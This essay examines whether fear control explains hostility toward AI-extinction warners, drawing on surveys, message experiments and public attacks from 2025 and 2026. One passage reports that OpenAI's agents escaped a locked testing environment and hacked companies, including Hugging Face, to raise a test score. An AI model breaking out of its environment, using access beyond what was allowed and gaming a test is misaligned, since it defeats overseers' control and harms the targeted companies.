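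The audience was very different from the general public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The average estimate of 50.5% was far above the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. People who find such warnings ridiculous or unbearable probably didn't attend. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show how much of the change came from answering the same questions twice or from wanting to be polite to him.

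Dropout adds to the uncertainty, because 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first survey did not fill in the second. Some may have left for unrelated reasons, but any who left because they thought Soares was scaremongering are the people whose opinions a study of derogation most needs.

The main question also excluded remedies by asking people to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A respondent who believed that governments would certainly step in and succeed could still answer 90%. The increase therefore shows that the audience became more worried about unrestrained development, but not whether they felt more or less helpless. The survey did not ask what they thought of Soares.

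### Extinction as the weakest theme

People comparing warnings about AI tend to prefer those about dangers other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (extinction or a comparable catastrophe).

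Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling while considering actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Unlike an ordinary rating scale, this method doesn't let people call every message important.

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranked worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

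The four authors are campaigners of a sort. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of people it can persuade to act on AI risks, and all four write that the public needs mobilising. They also write that extinction warnings moved them to act, so they are not hostile to such warnings. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on jobs and children and hope that the resulting laws also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They did publish how they ran the test, and they disclosed that one badly received message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") had pulled down the average for mental health.

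Each theme was represented by only three messages, and existential risk might have ranked higher with a different three. The ranking is also relative, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people keener to contact their representatives. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a comparison group that read no message, so the test can't show whether extinction messages backfired. Participants also didn't actually sign a petition.

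The focus groups complicate the result for jobs, because people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely thought of it as political, and often felt it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Workers who feel this way have a remedy they can carry out themselves, as does a parent worried about what a chatbot might say to her daughter. Nobody has a comparable remedy for extinction. Efficacy could therefore partly explain why jobs and children ranked above extinction, but those harms are also closer to people's lives, and most people think them more likely.

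The test may also be out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people find an AI takeover hard to imagine because nothing like it has happened. In July 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies to improve their score on a test. The incident was far less serious than extinction, but it gives readers a real event to picture. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the Harvard event also took place before the incident.

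### Whether reminders of death cause dismissal

Trippenbach and colleagues draw partly on terror management theory to explain why extinction messages fail. They argue that a title as stark as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch people's attention, but most are likely to dismiss it to defend themselves against the thought of death. Witte predicts a similar reaction but attributes it to the lack of a remedy.

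Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with warnings about AI. The evidence from other subjects is not strong either. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals that mentioned death were less persuasive than others when persuasion was measured the same day, but they still persuaded people on average.

Their own results fit the theory poorly. Weapons of mass destruction can kill the reader just as a rogue AI can, yet messages about them ranked third, above messages about inequality, which need not remind anyone of death. The weapons messages also scored best among the oldest respondents and Trump voters. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current worries about global security may have raised these scores, but worrying about war also brings death to mind.

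They also report that Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news stories about two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who killed themselves after using chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low by comparison. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that it concerns one's own death, not news of a stranger's. But many of the people searching were probably parents, for whom a child's death may be even more frightening than their own.

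A further difficulty is that Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After* among the successes that raised public interest in an issue, although the film showed millions of people dying. They explain that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War, so nuclear destruction was not remote from their experience. This explanation may be right, but it attributes the film's success mainly to familiarity and gives the fear of death only a small role.

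Low interest in extinction has simpler explanations than fear control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys in which the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. People who think a danger is unlikely have no reason to search for it online or write to a politician about it, so their inaction isn't a defense against fear. About 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI, but in the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can be concerned about something when a pollster brings it up and otherwise hardly think about it.

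### Fear, hope and a remedy

Johanna Roniger came closer to testing the effect of a remedy in an experiment for her Oxford master's dissertation, which is unpublished and dates from before 2025. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only these risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

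The fear article raised how people rated the risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of those who read the fear article gave the risk of an existential catastrophe the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating.

However, readers found the fear article less credible than the others. Roniger's analysis suggests that the article raised people's assessment of the risk by frightening them, but lowered it by seeming less believable. Fear had the larger effect. The article's lower credibility is the closest thing to evidence of message derogation in research on AI warnings, but the article was still the most persuasive about the danger.

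Support for particular policies followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support. It was highest after the hope article, though the three did not differ significantly. More frightened people supported regulation more, so calming readers does not explain the hope article's result. Roniger attributes that result at least partly to readers finding the hope article more credible and thinking regulation would be more effective.

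The fear article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, and people who felt more hopeful supported a pause less. Perhaps they reasoned that a pause was unnecessary if other people were already dealing with the problem. Describing what experts are doing can reassure readers without giving them a part in the solution, so it may make drastic action seem less necessary.

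Neither article seems to have made people want to avoid the subject. Those who read the fear article or the hope article had slightly stronger intentions than the control group to look for more information and to talk about AI risks during the next six months. Under Witte's model, we would expect avoidance among people who had read only about the danger. However, people who say they intend to read more about extinction may not do so.

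Roniger also notes that Republicans thought the risks were greater than other people did but supported regulation less. This doesn't fit the solution aversion that Campbell and Kay found among Republicans on the environment.

The experiment can't show what a missing remedy does on its own, because the fear article left out the mitigation efforts and was also more frightening. Roniger wrote the articles herself, one for each approach, and accepts that they differed in other ways too. She advises caution about the results in general, because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

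*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* applies Witte's model directly to AI, though it presents an argument rather than an experiment. It treats belief in a remedy as essential for constructive action, but Roniger's fear article increased support for regulation and for a pause without describing any efforts to reduce the risk.

None of these studies varied only efficacy and measured derogation, and there is no obvious sign that anyone has run such an experiment on AI warnings. Roniger's credibility ratings are a poor substitute because someone who found the fear article less believable may have been frightened and looking for a reason to dismiss it, or may have noticed that it was one-sided.

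## Whether fear control explains attacks on people who warn about AI

Some people warn that AI could cause human extinction, and critics have called them fear-mongers, traitors and members of a cartel. One explanation, based on Witte's model, is that the critics are frightened, see no way to avert the danger, and feel better if they can dismiss the warning. That explanation works only if five claims are all true.

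1. The warnings make people think the danger is greater. They do, at least modestly, judging by Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and by the self-selected audience at Harvard, whose median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, as Kestin and Soares report.
2. The warnings leave the public feeling that nothing can be done. This is plausible, because they give ordinary readers so little to do, but researchers have hardly measured how helpless readers feel afterwards.
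3. People who are frightened and see no remedy start to control their fear. The pooled evidence supports this only weakly.
4. Controlling fear includes disparaging the warning and whoever gave it. Experiments offer some support for the first half of this claim and almost none for the second. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale*, which applied Witte's model to AI, describes the denial of a message as mostly a matter of avoiding the threat.
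5. The people who attack the warners are frightened and see no remedy.

Even if the first four claims were true of the public, the attacks might come from people who are neither frightened nor helpless. The fifth claim therefore needs evidence about the attackers.

### Six attacks

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature". According to 404 Media, he wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic in reply of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), meaning that it was scaring people to get rules that favoured it over its competitors. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The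 Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticised its arguments or its prose. In *More Was Possible*, Collier wrote that the book is less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, uses examples that don't quite make sense, and doesn't fully explain its premises. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a chore to read but said it should have been a wake-up call, so a reader can dislike a warning and still believe it.

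The Spectator's *The end is nigh* described some of the people Yudkowsky had inspired, including Caroline Ellison, who ran a trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and an activist known as Ziz, whose group faces accusations over several murders and suicides. Reviewers may reasonably tell readers who an author is, but the conduct of people he inspired is irrelevant to whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

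In September 2026 the attacks became more political. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Days later, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" (The Journal, *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*). He also attacked "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and said Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (NDTV, *SICK Conspiracy*).

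Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI startup Cohere, objected that a few dominant companies wanted to set the rules for everyone. In The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he called them "a cartel by any other name".

*America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build*, a 2026 column in The Blaze, disputed the danger as well as the warners' motives. It recalled that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, when Amodei was the company's research director. "GPT-2 didn't destroy civilization," the columnist wrote. But by the column's own account, OpenAI had been worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, so civilisation's survival doesn't show that the company was wrong.

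| Attack | Disputes the claim | Derogates the message | Derogates the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks on Anthropic | | "Fear-mongering" | Anthropic wants rules that favour it |
| Collier on the book | Premises need more explanation | Incoherent | |
| The Spectator on the book | | | Yudkowsky inspired disreputable people |
| Trump on the September warnings | AI takeover is a "hoax" | | "Traitors", "perfect little angel" |
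| Gomez on the leading companies | | | A "cartel" |
| The Blaze on Amodei and Coxon | Earlier fears proved excessive | | Alarm brings celebrity and influence |

An accusation about motives may be fair. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the outside evaluators Amodei favours have ties to his company, Anthropic. For instance, the evaluator METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A reader who doesn't fear AI might still ask whether METR is independent enough.

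### Whether the attackers were frightened and helpless

The attackers are unusually powerful and don't sound helpless. The people warning about AI want the government to regulate it, and Trump runs that government. Sacks advised him. Trump wrote that the United States already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. Sacks told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "to agree not to build it". In Witte's terms, both men claimed that an effective response was available.

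Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), fits her description much better. He was mainly worried about losing his job, but he also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on people. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He was worried and felt helpless, but the article doesn't quote him attacking anyone. He is only one example, but the people with most reason to feel helpless about AI usually lack a platform to attack its critics.

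It is also unclear whether the attackers thought the danger was serious. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks from May 2025, five months before he attacked Clark's essay. He called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said the concerns were "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He seems to have considered the danger moderate and to have had a low opinion of the people describing it.

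Some insults would also do little to calm a frightened person. If Amodei wants to form a cartel, AI could still kill everyone, and the cartel would be an additional problem. "Hoax" is a better candidate for fear control than "cartel", because there is nothing to fear if he invented the danger to sell his products. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. That suggestion is also a better candidate than "cartel".

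In a clip that Freedom Bunker reproduces, Sacks also worries that a company might train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, and calls this "a recipe for Frankenstein". He would be unlikely to dwell on that danger if he were trying to persuade himself that AI is harmless.

A defender of the fear control explanation could reply that someone who has calmed himself by deciding the danger is a hoax will sound unafraid. Powerful people can feel helpless too. Trump claimed that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, and if he believed this, he may have thought an American slowdown was pointless. But he would also have had an ordinary political reason to oppose one, since he wants to beat China.

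Hostility alone reveals very little about whether a critic is frightened. Suppose a fifth of an audience is frightened and sees no remedy, and that 54% of these people disparage the warning, compared with 46% of everyone else. (Those percentages borrow the size of the effect that Allen and Witte found for efficacy and defensive responses.) The share of frightened and helpless people among the disparagers would be

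(0.2 × 0.54) ÷ (0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.46) ≈ 0.23

Knowing that someone had disparaged the warning would raise the chance that he was frightened and helpless from 20% to only 23%.

### Support for the same warnings

Many prominent people endorsed the warnings that others attacked. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September essay, though Nadella added that a handful of companies must not control the outcome. A year earlier, the investor Reid Hoffman had defended Anthropic against Sacks (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, thezvi quotes the computer scientist Bart Selman calling the book essential reading for policymakers.

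The public mostly agreed with the call to slow down. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026. About 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, so about four in five of those who took a side were in favour. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from the same week, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely.

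These polls make it unlikely that the warnings drove most of the public into denial, but they can't rule out fear control in a minority. They also didn't measure what people thought of those who gave the warnings. The Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests this would have been worth measuring, since 73% worried that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm, and people can accept a company's warning while distrusting the company.

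Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who campaigns for tighter control of AI, told Axios that "the Oligarchs" were finally having to admit they had lied about the dangers. Bannon would score high on a questionnaire about source derogation, yet he thinks the danger is real and wants the government to act.

Olle Häggström is another hostile believer. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on improving later models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but the new offer looked to him more like 85, and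 he thinks the car needs to stop. He assumes that Anthropic would need six more generations of models to reach the level of capability he has in mind, so the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

Häggström thinks the danger is extreme and the proposed remedy useless, so Witte's model would predict fear control. But his attack doesn't relieve his fear. He would feel much better if he could believe that 14 days was enough. He is angry because he wants a stronger remedy, so his post is an attempt at danger control.

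### Other explanations

Fear control has at least four rivals, and they disagree about what should make attacks more or less common.

| Explanation | Attacks should increase when | Attacks should decrease when |
|---|---|---|
| Fear control | The danger seems close and nothing seems able to stop it | People learn of a response that would work |
| Commercial or political interest | A warner demands a policy that would cost the critic money or votes | The policy exempts or benefits the critic |
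| Reasoned disagreement | The argument has obvious gaps or a forecast fails | Better evidence appears, with or without a remedy |
| Low perceived threat | A danger that seems trivial dominates public debate | An incident makes the danger believable |
| Dislike of the remedy | The warning comes with a policy the critic opposes on principle | The same warning comes with a policy the critic likes |

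Self-interest could explain many of the September attacks. Gomez's startup competes with the large companies whose coordination he objected to. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Huang said that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* reports that in January he had blamed "doomers" for the public backlash against AI. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei supports American export controls against China, so the newspaper had a reason to object other than fear of AI.

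But an explanation based on self-interest can easily be made to fit whatever position someone takes. When Altman supports a slowdown, a cynic can say that regulation would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. If he had opposed it, the same cynic could have said that he was protecting OpenAI's revenue. The explanation is testable only if someone works out who would gain and who would lose before learning their positions.

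Trump's interests are also hard to determine. He has tied his economic plans to data centres, and Basu argues that he sees the AI boom as his own achievement. That would explain why he took the warnings personally and listed them as hoaxes alongside the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Yet later that month the White House issued an accord with AI companies that, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called for steps similar to Amodei's own proposal for outside evaluators.

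Reasoned disagreement explains more of the book reviews than fear control does. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, disputed the book's argument rather than its authors' motives. Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, pointed out that many predictions of catastrophe have been wrong, and that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. But he added that someone who has repeatedly predicted doom can still be right, and he warned readers about their own motivated reasoning, since "we have every incentive to disbelieve" the book's arguments.

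Experts who had never read a frightening book about AI might disagree just as much. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, and others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first group tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated.

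Overall, 43% of the experts thought the risks were overstated, and 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. Many of these experts therefore doubted the danger without being hostile to people who work on AI safety.

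The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. About 63% of the whole sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, or had only heard the name. Field suggests explaining such concepts better. That would help if unfamiliarity caused the scepticism, but people who find the subject silor unbearable have little reason to read about it. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, so those with strong opinions may have been overrepresented.

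Low perceived threat can explain why people disbelieve a warning but not why they attack it, because Witte's model predicts that people who perceive little threat will ignore the warning. They need another reason to object, such as what they would lose if the warner's proposals were adopted. Someone who thinks AI is no more dangerous than a spreadsheet wouldn't care that Yudkowsky disagrees, but might object when he asks the government to ban it.

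Dislike of the remedy may turn many sceptics into critics. In a climate experiment by Campbell and Kay, people read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then judged a policy for dealing with it. Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise that much when the policy was regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014). The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

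Sacks's comments fit that pattern. In August 2026 he called a proposed oversight body "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that it would delay new models and let China win. If he mainly objects to regulation, he should be less hostile to a warning about the same danger that recommends private investment in safer AI. He should be less hostile to a warning that offers any remedy he thinks would work, whoever runs it, if he is controlling his fear.

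Polls of voters also suggest a political explanation. Trump and Harris voters were about equally likely to fear that AI would destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll described in Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*. But about three quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, compared with half of Republicans. If the two parties' voters are equally frightened, fear can't easily explain why they disagree about the pace. However, the two polls used different samples and questions, and CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship.

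### When the warnings included demands

Amodei's two essays look like a natural test of fear control because they recommended actions. In September he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreements with countries such as China. His second essay, on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. They included mandatory testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

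The attacks continued, and many were about the plan. The day after the second essay, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argued that the regulations he proposed would depend on institutions controlled by his associates, and pointed out that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Vice President JD Vance had already said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". These complaints are about what the warnings asked for, so they fit interest or dislike of the remedy better than fear control.

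The attacks do not show that the plan failed to reduce fear, because nobody counted them or knows how many there would have been without it. The September essay appeared after Coxon resigned and OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and shortly before the midterm elections. Any of these events could have increased hostility. The plan may also have calmed some critics while provoking others, like the water tax in the invented town.

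The plan also gave ordinary people hardly anything to do. Amodei addressed companies and governments, so reading the essays gave a worried truck driver no more control over AI. The second essay was discouraging for readers who think only a complete stop would work, because Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* quotes the researcher David Krueger, who says that "regulation is not enough" and wants an indefinite international moratorium.

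Clark's 2025 essay isn't a clean comparison either. He made only mild requests of AI companies in it, but Sacks still accused Anthropic of regulatory capture because he already associated the company with state regulation. It is hard for people known for supporting regulation to publish a warning without opponents reading demands into it.

### Whether warners should offer remedies they doubt

If low efficacy caused some of the hostility, people who warn about AI would have a reason to give the public something to do. But some of them don't believe that the actions the public would accept most readily would work. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because he said humanity was obviously not going to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human interests. Anyone who holds that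 view and promotes a petition to calm readers could fairly be accused of misleading them.

The dispute is partly about tactics. Astral Codex Ten describes a split between incrementalists, who think cautious language keeps academics, companies and officials listening, and Yudkowsky's institute, which thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might respond to a blunt case. Each side says what it believes and also thinks its own style is more persuasive.

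The strongest practical argument against offering a weak remedy is that it could displace a better one. In Roniger's experiment, people who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause. A campaigner who thinks only a pause would save anyone might therefore do harm by making readers hopeful about safety testing. He could also lose credibility if they learned that he didn't think testing would be enough.

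However, an action can be worth taking even if it will probably fail. Ruth, the retired lawyer, gave the disarmament campaign a 3% chance of success. She might still join, since it would take only a few evenings and success would mean avoiding a nuclear war. Someone giving a warning can tell people the odds and ask them to act anyway.

Candour may also discourage action less than Witte's model implies, since neither Hart and Feldman's discouraging climate stories nor the health messages that presented the recommended remedy as ineffective made people less willing to act on average. But those studies don't show whether candour makes people more hostile to the messenger.

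A warner's prediction about whether a remedy will work can be self-fulfilling. Suppose 200,000 people would write to their legislators if they expected others to do the same, and 100,000 letters would force a vote. If they trust the warner, nobody will write if he predicts failure, and all 200,000 will write if he predicts success. He can honestly tell them that the campaign will work if enough of them join.

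That defence applies when people doubt that others will take part, but not when they doubt that the remedy would work. Sending more letters can't make a security measure work against a machine that can defeat it, which was Soares's objection to *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei can honestly recommend safeguards because he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Soares can't honestly recommend them, but he can honestly ask people to campaign for a ban and tell them how likely he thinks they are to get one.
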